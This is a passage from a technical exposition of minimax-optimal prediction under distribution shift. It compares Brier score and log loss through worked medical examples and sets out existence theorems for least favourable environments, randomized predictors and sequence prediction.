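The two scores can also disagree when the prevalence is fixed and something else shifts. In van Ommen's problem, a doctor predicts whether a patient has lung cancer from whether the patient has chest pain and takes aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The frequency of cancer and the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are the same at every hospital, but prescribing habits differ, and the modeller has no data from the target hospital. The environment set therefore contains every distribution that results from changing how often patients with and without cancer take aspirin.

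The numerical example is simplified, with numbers chosen for easy algebra rather than realism. Half the patients are sick. Half of the sick patients who take the drug have the symptom, as do half of the healthy patients who don't take it. All other patients have the symptom. A patient without the symptom is therefore sick if taking the drug and healthy if not, so the diagnosis is uncertain only for patients with the symptom.

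To make every patient with the symptom equally likely to be sick or healthy, the adversary would need two thirds of sick patients to take the drug and two thirds of healthy patients to go without it. But a third of all patients would then have no symptom, and the predictor would diagnose them perfectly. The adversary does better by lowering both shares to 59% under the Brier score, or to 55% under log loss. This makes patients with the symptom slightly easier to diagnose, but more patients have it.

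Each treatment has a curve that gives the Bayes risk among its patients as a function of their probability of disease. By Van Ommen's theorem, an environment is a worst case exactly when a single straight line lies on or above all these curves and touches the curve of every treatment in use, at the disease probability among its patients. (With more than two possible diagnoses, the line becomes a plane.) In the example, healthy patients must therefore have the same expected loss whether or not they take the drug, and the same must hold for sick patients. Otherwise the adversary could raise the risk by changing who takes it.

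This condition is enough to find the forecasts. Let p be the forecast probability of disease for a patient who has the symptom and doesn't take the drug. By symmetry, the forecast for a patient who has the symptom and does take the drug is 1 − p. A healthy patient without the drug has the symptom half the time, so the expected Brier score is p²/2. A healthy patient on the drug always has the symptom, and the score is (1 − p)². The two are equal when p = 0.586. Under log loss the condition is

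−½ ln(1 − p) = −ln p,

which means that 1 − p = p², so p = 0.618. If a clinic treats patients whose probability of disease is above 0.6, it will treat this patient under log loss but not under the Brier score. The difference is small, but van Ommen concludes that the decision-maker should choose the loss function before using the method.

Both predictors have a much lower worst-case risk than a constant forecast of 0.5, which ignores the inputs. The worst-case risk is 0.172 rather than 0.25 under the Brier score, and 0.481 rather than 0.693 under log loss. A method that used only inputs with a stable relation to the disease would have to forecast 0.5, because neither the drug nor the symptom has such a relation here, separately or together.

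### Infinite risk and the causal predictor

Squared error on a numeric label is unbounded, which makes one well-known result easy to prove. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) considers linear predictors and a set of environments in which the inputs can shift by any amount, but Y always depends on its causes in the same way. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is then the causal one, whose coefficients are the effects of the direct causes on Y.

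A single input shows why. Let Y = bX + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and let the adversary set X to any value t. A predictor wX then has the risk

(b − w)²t² + σ².

If w = b, the first term is zero and the risk is σ² in every environment. For any other w, the risk grows without limit as t grows. With b = 1 and w = 0.99, the extra risk is 0.01 at t = 10 and 100 at t = 1,000. The risk also grows without limit for any predictor that gives weight to an effect of Y, such as X₂ in Arjovsky's example.

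*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) uses a related argument for when the modeller doesn't know how strongly an outside variable moves the inputs. For any linear predictor other than the causal one, the proof constructs a model that fits the training distribution exactly. But in this model, changing the outside variable shifts an input so far that the predictor's error exceeds any chosen number.

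These arguments say little about how accurate the causal predictor is. It wins because its rivals have infinite risk, even if σ² is large and the rivals do better in every environment that is likely to arise. The result also depends on the size of the shifts. Suppose a hidden factor affects both X and Y, so that their noise terms have covariance c, and let v be the variance of the noise in X. If the adversary can shift X by at most T in either direction, the worst-case risk is

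(b − w)²(T² + v) + 2(b − w)c + σ²,

and its minimum is at w = b + c/(T² + v), not at b. With c = 0.5 and v = 1, the best coefficient is b + 0.25 for T = 1 and about b + 0.005 for T = 10. The causal coefficient is optimal only in the limit.

Bühlmann gives a general version of this trade-off by splitting a predictor's error into a part that can be predicted from observed variables that mark the environment, such as the hospital, and a remainder. The worst-case risk for shifts of strength γ is the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the predictable part. Minimising this risk at γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and higher values of γ penalise the predictable part more. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) concludes that standard training may do better than causal methods when shifts are small enough.

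Worst-case squared error can fail to distinguish between predictors when shifts are too strong. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) considers interventions that move both the inputs and the label by any amount. Every linear predictor, including the causal one, then has infinite worst-case risk. The causal predictor regains its advantage if the shifts in the label are limited.

Under the Brier score, no predictor has infinite risk, so the modeller can't rule out every rival to the causal predictor at once and has to compare finite risks. In a logistic regression with log-odds wX, if X moves far in the wrong direction, the log loss grows roughly in proportion to the distance, while the Brier score levels off near 1. That is still much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, so giving a fixed weight to a cue that can move without limit remains a bad idea. But a predictor that limits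 the influence of a shifting cue may have a lower worst-case risk than one that ignores it.

Kühne and colleagues give an example where this happens. The label is a fair coin flip and there are two binary inputs. How X₂ depends on the label varies between environments. X₁ equals the label when X₂ = 0 and differs from it with probability p < 1/2 when X₂ = 1. A predictor restricted to inputs with a stable relation to the label must ignore both inputs and forecast 0.5, which gives a Brier risk of 0.25.

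When X₂ = 0, a better predictor forecasts the value of X₁ and is never wrong. When X₂ = 1, it forecasts 1 − p if X₁ = 1 and p if X₁ = 0, for an expected squared error of p(1 − p). With p = 0.1, its risk is at most 0.09 in every environment. Log loss ranks the two predictors the same way, at most 0.33 compared with 0.69 for the invariant predictor, because the forecasts of 0 and 1 are always correct. The invariant predictor can therefore lose even under an unbounded loss, as long as the adversary can't make the better predictor's risk infinite.

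### Between absolute error and log loss

Some losses are bounded but have a higher limit than the Brier score. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, use a family of losses with a parameter β of at least 1. If h is the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred, the loss is

β(1 − h^(1/β)).

At β = 1 this is 1 − h, the absolute error. As β grows, it approaches −ln h, which machine-learning researchers usually call cross-entropy. For any finite β the loss can't exceed β:

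| Loss | h = 0.5 | h = 0.01 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (absolute error) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| β = 1.4 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| β = 2 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 2 |
| β = 11 | 0.67 | 3.76 | 11 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 4.61 | infinite |

As in Farnia and Tse's work, the adversary represents the uncertainty that comes from limited data. It must keep the averages that link inputs to labels within a tolerance of their values in the training sample. Each loss in the family is at least as large as the absolute error, so if the true distribution is one the adversary could choose, the worst-case risk is also an upper bound on the predictor's expected absolute error. A smaller β gives a tighter bound, since the loss exceeds the absolute error by at most β − 1.

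For finite β, however, these losses aren't proper scoring rules. If a label has probability 0.7, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.84 at β = 2, 0.95 at β = 1.4 and 1 at β = 1. The minimax predictor therefore doesn't report the probabilities of the least favourable environment directly. Bondugula and colleagues show that, when β is above 1, these can be recovered by raising each forecast probability to the power (β − 1)/β and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At β = 2 this turns 0.84 back into 0.7. Building this conversion into the loss makes it proper.

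Their experiments test robustness to wrong labels, not to a change of environment. They trained image classifiers on several standard datasets after replacing a fraction of the training and validation labels at random, and repeated each experiment five times. They chose β by cross-validation from eight values between 1.05 and 11. With 40% of labels corrupted, the average results on two of the datasets, in per cent, were:

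| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, minimax | 82.6 | 68.3 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
| Intermediate β, minimax | 83.5 | 12.2 | 52.7 | 23.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 | 6.1 |

The intermediate loss had the highest accuracy of these three on both datasets, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, cross-entropy was much better calibrated, meaning its forecast probabilities were much closer to observed frequencies. With clean labels, the intermediate loss and cross-entropy differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. The case for limiting the penalty is therefore strongest when some apparent mistakes are label errors.

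### Image corruption measured with both losses

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a preprint from October 2026, measures the same predictors with both losses as the test images get worse. Its method gives each image a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the training data. The set is larger when the training data contain fewer similar images. The method then chooses the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss over the set, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. This is meant to reduce the average of the largest losses, such as the worst 5%.

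The researchers tested a neural network trained on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images. They used the original test images, which came from different patients, and versions corrupted at five levels of severity. They set the threshold on uncorrupted validation images, averaged results over three runs, and looked at the worst 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of losses. They repeated the experiment with images of blood cells. For comparison, they included two methods that train directly on the largest losses and one that builds credal sets from ten networks.

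Under log loss, the new method's largest losses were no higher than those of the other methods, and its advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. Under the Brier score, the advantage grew much less, because confident mistakes already score close to the maximum. How much a robust method appears to help under severe shift therefore depends partly on the loss used to measure it.

Ignoring losses below a threshold also removes the incentive to forecast true probabilities. In one of the preprint's examples, the first of two labels has a true probability of 0.8. The best forecast for that label is 0.61 with a log-loss threshold of 0.5, and 0.65 with a binary Brier threshold of 0.125. If the Brier threshold rises to 0.25, the best forecast is 0.5. This forecast is uninformative, but it counts as perfect because its score is 0.25 whichever label occurs, so it never exceeds the threshold.

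### Weak penalties for rare events

The main drawback of a bounded loss is that it hardly penalises confident mistakes about rare events. Suppose the prevalence in the medical-test example of label shift can't exceed 1%. The minimax choice under both the Brier score and log loss is then to train at 1%, which gives a worst-case Brier risk of 0.0096 and a worst-case log loss of 0.045. A predictor that ignores the test and assigns everyone a zero probability of disease misses every sick person, yet its worst-case Brier risk is 0.0100, only 4% higher. Its worst-case log loss is infinite. Even if it assigns everyone a one-in-a-million probability instead, its worst-case log loss is 0.138, three times the minimum.

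If the adversary can also choose high prevalences, the Brier score penalises this predictor, whose risk is 1 where everyone is sick. But a modeller who knows that the disease will stay rare has no reason to include such environments. A more direct solution is to base the loss on the decisions made from the forecast.

The credal preprint does this in a simulation of hospital triage, where patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis. Sending a septic patient home incurs a loss of 20, unnecessary precautions for a healthy patient a loss of 6 to 8, and appropriate care a loss of at most 2. The training data contained only about six cases of septic patients with unusual symptoms. An ordinary neural network, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, averaged a loss of 10.2 on its worst cases. The credal method reduced this to 6.7, while the average loss over all patients rose from 1.63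 to 1.97. When the training data contained 30 of the unusual cases, the worst-case averages were closer, at 7.4 for the ordinary network and 6.5 for the credal method. These losses are bounded too, so a finite penalty can protect rare cases if it is large enough relative to the loss from caution.

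## When does a minimax-optimal predictor exist?

In the worked example with the stable cue S and the shifting cue Z, a minimax-optimal predictor exists, and training at a = 0.5 produces it. In other problems, worst-case risks can approach a limit that no predictor reaches, or a minimax-optimal predictor can exist but no training environment in the set produces it.

### Four separate questions

People often treat these questions as one:

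- Is the minimax value finite, or does every predictor have infinite worst-case risk?
- Does some predictor attain the minimax value?
- Does some environment attain the highest Bayes risk, or do environments only approach it?
- Is the minimax-optimal predictor the Bayes predictor of a single environment in the set?

In the worked example, the answers depend on which agreement probabilities a the adversary may choose:

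| Allowed values of a | Minimax value | Does a predictor attain it? | Highest Bayes risk | Does an environment attain it? | Is the minimax predictor a Bayes predictor in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1875 | Yes | 0.1875 | Yes, at a = 0.5 | Yes |
| Only 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1875 | Yes | 0.080 | Yes, at both | No |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 0.1875 | Yes | 0.1875, as a limit | No | No |

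The predictor that uses only S is minimax-optimal in every row. In the last row, the Bayes risk H(a) rises towards 0.1875 as a falls towards 0.5, but a can't equal 0.5. Any predictor's worst-case risk is at least H(a) for every allowed a, so it is at least 0.1875. The S-only predictor has exactly this risk. But it is not the Bayes predictor for any environment in the set, because Z is informative in all of them.

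There is also no best training environment inside this set, because moving a closer to 0.5 always lowers the worst-case risk slightly. The practical effect is tiny. Training at a = 0.51 gives a worst-case risk of 0.18756, and a modeller who can build a training set with a = 0.5 doesn't have to stay inside the adversary's set.

### Finitely many inputs and labels

If there are finitely many inputs and labels, a minimax-optimal predictor exists for any environment set, under both the Brier score and log loss. A predictor is then a finite table of probabilities. In the worked example, the table has four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each combination of S and Z. The set of these tables is compact, meaning that every sequence of tables has a subsequence that converges to a table in the set.

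The proof also requires worst-case risk to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never higher than the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. This rules out upward jumps that can leave a function without a minimum. For example, a function that equals q for q above 0 but jumps up to 1 at q = 0 has an infimum of 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, but never takes that value.

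The proof has three steps:

1. In a single environment, the risk is a weighted sum of losses. The Brier score is continuous in the forecast. Log loss goes to infinity as the probability given to the label goes to 0, and it is infinite at 0, so it has no upward jump there. The risk is therefore lower semicontinuous under both.
2. Worst-case risk inherits this property. If it is above some number c at a predictor f, then some environment gives f a risk above c. Predictors close enough to f also have a risk above c in that environment, so their worst-case risk is above c too.
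3. Take a sequence of predictors whose worst-case risks approach the infimum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some predictor f*. By lower semicontinuity, the worst-case risk of f* is no higher than the infimum, so f* attains it.

The minimax value is also finite, because with K labels, forecasting 1/K for each gives a log loss of ln K in every environment. The argument doesn't require the environment set to be convex or to contain its limits, so the second column of answers in the table is "yes" throughout.

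The argument extends to countably many inputs if the number of labels is finite. We can choose convergent subsequences one input at a time. Because the losses are never negative, the limiting predictor's risk is no higher than the limit of the risks.

Under the Brier score, the minimax-optimal predictor is often also unique. If two different predictors f and g were both minimax-optimal, the average of their forecasts would have a lower risk in each environment than the average of their risks, by a quarter of the expected value of (f − g)². If every input has at least some fixed positive probability in every environment, the averaged forecast would therefore have a lower worst-case risk than f and g, which is impossible. In the worked example, each combination of cues has a probability of at least 15% when a is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the S-only predictor is the only minimax-optimal one.

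### What the minimax theorem requires

A minimax-optimal predictor can exist even if the minimax is higher than the maximin, as the two hospitals with a = 0.1 and a = 0.9 show. A standard version of the minimax theorem guarantees that the two values are equal if both players choose from convex sets, at least one of these sets is compact, and risk is linear in the environment, convex in the predictor, and satisfies a semicontinuity condition.

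Risk is linear in the environment, so adding mixtures of environments doesn't change any predictor's worst-case risk. When the set of environments is convex, the adversary can choose these mixtures, which closes the gap in the two-hospital game.

The modeller can hedge by averaging forecasts, because the Brier score and log loss are both convex in the forecast. An averaged forecast therefore never has a higher risk than the average risk of the forecasts it combines.

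Plotting each predictor as a point whose coordinates are its risks at the two hospitals shows how these conditions work together. The predictors trained at one hospital lie at (0.591, 0.080) and (0.080, 0.591), and the S-only predictor lies at (0.1875, 0.1875). The region made up of every point above and to the right of some predictor's point is convex, because forecasts can be averaged. No predictor has both risks below 0.1875, so a straight line separates this region from the square of points where both risks are below that number. The slope of the line gives the adversary's weights, here one half each. Every predictor's weighted risk is at least 0.1875, so the equal mixture is least favourable.

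Compactness ensures that a player has a best move, rather than only a sequence of ever-better moves. Grünwald and Dawid use two versions of this condition, one for each player. If the modeller's possible actions form a compact set and the loss is bounded below and lower semicontinuous in the action, the game has a value and the modeller has a minimax action. If instead the distributions form a compact convex set, and expected loss is bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the distribution, the game has a value and some distribution has the highest Bayes risk. (Upper semicontinuity rules out downward jumps at a limit.) When a is restricted to values above 0.5, the modeller's set is compact but the adversary's isn't, so only the modeller has a best move.

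With finitely many inputs and labels, the minimax and maximin values are equal under log loss, even though the loss can be infinite. Suppose the modeller replaces each forecast with 99.9% of itself plus 0.1% of the uniform forecast. This makes the loss bounded and raises it by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, whichever label occurs. The two values are equal in the bounded game, so they differ by at most about 0.001 in the original game. This bound shrinks to zero as the share of the uniform forecast does, so the two values are also equal in the original game.

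### Existence theorems for general outcomes

Grünwald and Dawid prove several results for forecasting a single unknown outcome without inputs, using the following terms. An action's loss can be written as a list with one entry per outcome, and the risk set contains the lists of all actions, including randomised ones. The closure of a set is the set together with all its limits. Distributions converge weakly if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges, and a weakly closed set contains all its weak limits. A set of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set of outcomes has probability above 1 − ε under all of them. When the outcomes are a countable list of separate labels, the compact set is a finite set of labels.

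| Outcomes | Loss | Set of distributions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Bounded | Convex and closed | The game has a finite value, and some distribution in the set has the highest Bayes risk |
| Finite | Bounded, with a closed risk set | Convex | A minimax action exists; it is a Bayes action for some distribution in the closure and forms a saddle point with it there |
| Any metric space | For each action, bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the outcome | Convex, weakly closed and tight | The game has a value, and some distribution in the set has the highest Bayes risk |
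| Any metric space | Possibly unbounded, with the conditions below | Convex, with a distribution that attains the highest Bayes risk | That distribution is part of a saddle point |
| Any metric space | Possibly unbounded, with the conditions below | Convex and tight | The game has a value, and a minimax action exists |

The last two rows require every distribution in the set to have a Bayes action and a finite Bayes risk, and these risks to be bounded above. They also require a form of continuity. If distributions Qₙ in the set converge weakly to Q₀ and their Bayes risks are bounded below, then expected losses under Q₀ must be well defined and Q₀ must have a Bayes action. It must also be possible to choose Bayes actions for Q₀ and the Qₙ so that, under every P in the set, the expected loss of Q₀'s action is at most the limit inferior of the expected losses of the Qₙ's actions.

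Each proof relies on the losses being bounded. With finitely many outcomes, the proof takes a sequence of actions whose worst-case losses approach the value of the game. Each action has a list of losses, one for each outcome. These lists lie in a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence converges to the list of an available action. If the losses were unbounded, some entries could grow without limit.

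With infinitely many outcomes, an upper bound on the loss stops expected loss from disappearing in the limit. Suppose Qₙ gives probability 1/n to outcome n, where the loss is n, and the remaining probability to outcome 0, where the loss is 0. The expected loss is 1 for every n, but Qₙ converges weakly to a distribution that always produces outcome 0, whose expected loss is 0. If the loss were at most C, the expected loss under Qₙ would be at most C/n, so it would converge to 0, the expected loss under the limit.

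Log loss falls outside the bounded results, but Grünwald and Dawid show that it meets the continuity condition in important cases. With countably many labels, a minimax forecast exists for any convex set of distributions whose entropies have a finite upper limit, even if the set isn't tight. If two distributions in the set have entropies within ε of the upper limit, their equal mixture also belongs to the set, so its entropy can't exceed the limit. Under log loss, mixing two very different distributions would raise the entropy by more than ε, so the two must be close. A sequence with entropies approaching the limit therefore converges. The distribution it converges to gives the minimax forecast, although its entropy can be lower than the value of the game.

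### Infinitely many labels

A bounded loss keeps the minimax value finite, but that doesn't mean a predictor attains it. Suppose the labels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the adversary may choose any distribution over them, and there are no inputs. If q(y) is the probability that the modeller gives to label y, the multiclass Brier score is

1 − 2q(y) + Σ q(j)²,

where the sum is over all labels j. The probabilities must sum to 1, so they become arbitrarily small as the labels continue. The adversary can therefore make the middle term as close to 0 as it likes, and the worst-case risk is

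1 + Σ q(j)².

The sum is positive for every probability distribution. Spreading the forecast evenly over the first n labels makes the sum 1/n, so the worst-case risk is 1.1 with ten labels and 1.001 with a thousand. The infimum is 1, but no forecast attains it. As n grows, the probability of each label tends to 0, and assigning 0 to every label isn't a probability distribution.

The adversary has no best move either, because the Bayes risk of a distribution p is 1 − Σ p(j)², which can approach 1 but never reach it. The game still has a value of 1. Under log loss, every forecast q in this game has infinite worst-case risk, because −ln q(y) grows without limit, so every predictor is trivially minimax-optimal.

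The set of all distributions isn't tight, because the adversary can put all the probability on labels beyond any finite list. Limiting the average label makes the set tight. Suppose the label is the number of times a patient returns to hospital, and the average is at most 1 in every environment. The probability of more than 100 returns is then below 1%, and a similar bound holds for any other number. A minimax forecast now exists, and it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3 returns.

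The squared probabilities sum to 0.3, so the score is 0.5 for no returns, increases by 0.2 with each further return up to four, and stays at 1.3 beyond that. The score never exceeds 0.5 + 0.2y, so its expected value is at most 0.7 when the average number of returns is at most 1. The forecast has an average of exactly 1 and a Bayes risk of 0.7, so no forecast has a lower worst-case risk.

This forecast gives no probability to four or more returns, so its log loss is infinite in environments where they occur, which the adversary may choose. The minimax forecast under log loss gives y returns a probability of 1/2^(y + 1), for y = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its log loss is (y + 1) ln 2, so its worst-case risk is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

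When the label is continuous, adding a set's limits to it can cause new problems. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of all distributions on the real line that have a density, mean 0 and variance 1. The weak closure of this set includes the distribution that puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1. That distribution has no density, its entropy relative to ordinary length is minus infinity, and it has no Bayes action under log loss. Closing the set, as with a = 0.5, therefore doesn't always repair a missing endpoint.

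### Inputs missing from the least favourable environment

When the predictor also sees inputs, the least favourable environment may not determine a single predictor, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Farnia and Tse prove a weak and a strong version of their theorem, which differ on this point.

The weak version guarantees that at least one Bayes predictor of an environment with the highest Bayes risk is minimax-optimal. It assumes finitely many inputs and labels, a bounded loss, a closed risk set and a convex, closed environment set. The strong version guarantees that every such predictor is minimax-optimal. It requires a convex environment set, a Bayes predictor for every environment in the set, and continuity, but not a bounded loss or finitely many inputs. Continuity means that if environments converge, the expected losses of their Bayes predictors converge, under every environment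 in the set, to the expected loss of the limiting environment's Bayes predictor.

To see the gap, suppose a clinic treats only adults, half of whom have a disease, and another treats only children, 90% of whom have it. The predictor sees the patient's age group, and the environment set contains the two clinics and all their mixtures. The adult clinic has a Bayes risk of 0.25 under the Brier score and the children's clinic has 0.09, so the adult clinic alone is least favourable. Log loss gives the same ordering. Training there leads to a forecast of 0.5 for adults but leaves the forecast for children completely open. All the following choices belong to Bayes predictors of the adult clinic:

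| Forecast for children | Brier risk at the children's clinic | Log loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.10 | infinite |

A predictor is minimax-optimal if its risk at the children's clinic is no higher than its risk at the adult clinic. The adult-clinic risk is 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.693 under log loss. Forecasting 0 for children exceeds this limit under both scores, while forecasting 1 exceeds it only under log loss. The Brier risk of an arbitrary forecast can't exceed 1, but a risk of 1 is still much worse than 0.25.

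The continuity condition fails in this example. If the training environment includes any children, its Bayes predictor forecasts 0.9 for them, however small their share. But when that share is 0, leaving only the adult clinic, a Bayes predictor can forecast anything for them.

The proof of the strong theorem mixes the least favourable environment with a small share λ of another environment P. The mixture's Bayes risk can't be higher than that of the least favourable environment, so the mixture's Bayes predictor has no higher risk in P than in the least favourable environment. The proof then lets λ go to 0 and, by continuity, the same is true of the Bayes predictor of the least favourable environment.

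Farnia and Tse avoid the gap in their applications by giving all environments the same distribution of inputs. They note that continuity then holds for log loss and squared error. With finitely many inputs and labels, it's also enough that every possible input has positive probability in the least favourable environment. That environment's Bayes predictor is then unique under a strictly proper scoring rule, so it must be the minimax-optimal one.

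Adding a few children to the training data would solve the two-clinic problem, but it can matter which clinic they come from. Suppose a third clinic treats only children, and 10% of them have the disease. If the added children all came from the clinic with a 90% disease rate, the predictor would forecast 0.9 for children, and its Brier risk at the third clinic would be 0.73. If equal numbers came from each of the two children's clinics, it would forecast 0.5, and its risk would be 0.25 at both.

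### When predictions have to be random

Under the Brier score and log loss, a modeller free to use any predictor gains nothing by drawing forecasts at random, because announcing the average forecast is at least as good. Under zero–one loss, there is no decision halfway between "heads" and "tails" to announce instead. A modeller who can't randomise therefore can't attain the minimax value of one half for the coin of unknown bias.

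Grünwald and Dawid point out that knowing the least favourable coin is fair does not help find the minimax strategy. The Bayes risk, the smaller of p and 1 − p, has a kink at one half, where the best guess switches from one label to the other. They prove that a sufficiently smooth Bayes risk prevents this problem. Suppose the set of distributions is convex, and that a distribution P* in it has a Bayes action and the highest Bayes risk in the set, which is finite. Suppose also that for every P in the set, P* lies strictly inside a line segment that ends at P, and that the Bayes risk is differentiable at P* along that segment. Then P* and its Bayes action form a saddle point.

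The maximum entropy machine of Farnia and Tse randomizes its predictions by an amount that depends on the inputs. It computes a weighted sum t of the inputs and predicts the positive label with probability (1 + t)/2, clipped to the range 0 to 1. At t = 0.4, it predicts the positive label 70% of the time.

*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition. It assumes a compact set of inputs, a continuous loss, and an adversary who picks the worst single input without seeing the model's random draw. Suppose several versions of a model, differing only in their random draw, all attain the lowest worst-case loss of any deterministic version. If no single input is worst for all of them, choosing among them at random gives a strictly lower worst-case loss. Randomness doesn't help with average loss on a fixed distribution,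 because at least one draw must do as well as the average over draws.

Von Oswald and colleagues used a memory task in which a network sees N items, can store only M of them, and then has to recall one. If it always stores the first M, it fails whenever it is asked about a later item. If it chooses at random which M to store, it fails with probability 1 − M/N, whichever item it is asked about. They trained transformers, a common type of neural network, on this task with random bits as an additional input. When the training objective put extra weight on hard inputs, the networks learned to use the bits and had some chance of success on every input. A network without varying random bits failed consistently on some inputs.

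Randomness can also help under the Brier score if the modeller may use only some predictors. Suppose a clinic can run only one of two tests, A or B, on each patient, and half the patients are sick. In one environment, A matches the diagnosis 90% of the time and B is no better than chance. In the other, the reverse is true. A predictor that always uses A has a risk of at least 0.25 in the environment where A is useless, and the same holds for B. The lowest worst-case risk without randomness is therefore 0.25, which the clinic could also achieve without testing by predicting a 50% chance of sickness for every patient.

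Now suppose the clinic tosses a coin to decide which test each patient gets, then forecasts 0.7 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. In either environment, the test matches the diagnosis 70% of the time on average, so the risk is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

This is also the maximin. If the adversary mixes the two environments equally, each test matches the diagnosis 70% of the time, so no single-test predictor has a risk below 0.21. The gap between 0.25 and 0.21 exists because the permitted predictors don't form a convex set. Averaging a predictor based on test A with one based on test B gives a predictor that needs both tests.

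Restricting the class of predictors can also leave it without a best one. Suppose a cue always matches the label in every environment, and the modeller uses logistic regression. Increasing the weight on the cue moves the forecasts closer to 0 and 1, and the risk falls towards 0. But the forecasts never reach 0 or 1 with finite weights, so no model in the class attains the infimum. Limiting the weights to a closed, bounded range ensures that a best model exists, but its risk is slightly above that infimum.

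### Sequence prediction

A result about forecasting sequences seems to hold without any of these conditions. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, considers a modeller who forecasts a sequence of labels from a finite set, seeing each label before forecasting the next. A single process generates the whole infinite sequence, and the modeller knows only that this process belongs to some set of processes. The measure of performance is the long-run average regret under log loss, where regret is the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the process.

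Ryabko proves that, for any set of processes, some predictor attains the lowest worst-case regret, and that this predictor can be a mixture of countably many processes from the set. The set doesn't have to be convex, closed or tight. Earlier work proved this only for sets where the lowest worst-case regret is zero.

When loss is averaged over time, a mixture of predictors can attain the infimum of worst-case regret. If a predictor has weight w in a mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most −ln w, however long the sequence is. For a weight of 1/1,000, this is 6.9 in total, or about 0.0007 per case over 10,000 cases. Suppose the mixture gives positive weight to each of a series of predictors whose worst-case regrets approach the infimum. In the long run, it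 does at least as well as every predictor in the series, so it attains the infimum. With a single forecast, the excess could be the full −ln w, because there are no other cases to average it over.

The harder part of the proof shows that countably many processes from the set are enough. One of Ryabko's examples is the set of all binary sequences in which the long-run frequency of ones is 1/3, each treated as a process that produces only that sequence. Always forecasting a 1/3 chance of a one gives an average log loss of 0.637, and no predictor can guarantee less. A mixture of countably many of these sequences does equally well, although each sequence alone gives every other sequence zero probability. This works because there are finitely many beginnings of each length, so the mixture can include a sequence for each one.

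The theorem is consistent with the failures in single-forecast games. The Brier game with no best forecast needs infinitely many labels, while Ryabko allows only finitely many. When a must be above 0.5, the modeller has a best predictor but the adversary has no best environment, which the theorem allows because it covers only the modeller's choice. Ryabko left open whether the minimax equals the maximin in sequence prediction and whether the adversary has a worst strategy. It was also an open question whether the result extends to other losses.

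The guarantee requires the true process to belong to the set. If it might not, a reasonable goal is to predict as well in the long run as the best member of the set. Ryabko cites his earlier result that, for some set, one predictor achieves this on every possible process, but every mixture of the set's members falls short by at least a fixed amount on some process. He therefore recommends making the set large enough to contain the true process, even if this raises the lowest worst-case regret above zero.

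## Which environment is least favourable for each kind of shift?

The theorems so far show when a least favourable environment or a minimax-optimal predictor exists, but not what it looks like, which depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the choice of training environment often makes no difference. When the association between a cue and the label shifts, the best training environment is often one where the cue adds no information about the label beyond the other inputs.

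### Covariate shift

Because covariate shift leaves P(y | x) fixed, a modeller with unlimited data and an unrestricted model gets the same Bayes predictor from every training environment that contains all the inputs. No other predictor has a lower risk in any environment, so the choice among these training environments does not affect the worst-case risk.

The least favourable environment may be a poor choice for training. In the earlier example of two clinics, it was the adult clinic, whose data give no information about children.

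The choice starts to matter when the model is misspecified, meaning that no function in the permitted class matches P(y | x). Wen, Yu and Greiner made this connection in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (2014). As an illustration, suppose a disease affects 20% of people in age group 0, 20% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, but the forecast has to be a straight line in the group number. The adversary can choose any mix of ages:

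| Training shares of groups 0, 1 and 2 | Forecasts | Worst-case Brier risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.19, 0.43, 0.68 | 0.215 |
| One third each | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.200 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.1825 |

In the last row the forecast is off by 0.15 in every group, so the risk is the same for every mix of ages. No other line has a lower risk in that training environment, so by the constant-risk argument this line is minimax among straight lines. An unrestricted model would have a risk of 0.16 whichever of the three environments it was trained in.

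Limited data are another reason the input distribution matters, and they favour a uniform one. Suppose the modeller drops the straight line and estimates the probability p in each group by the observed frequency among that group's n training cases. The expected Brier risk then exceeds the Bayes risk by p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). With 300 cases split 80%, 10% and 10%, the smaller groups have 30 cases each and the excess could be 0.0083. With 100 cases in each group it can't exceed 0.0025, and any other split leaves some group with fewer than 100.

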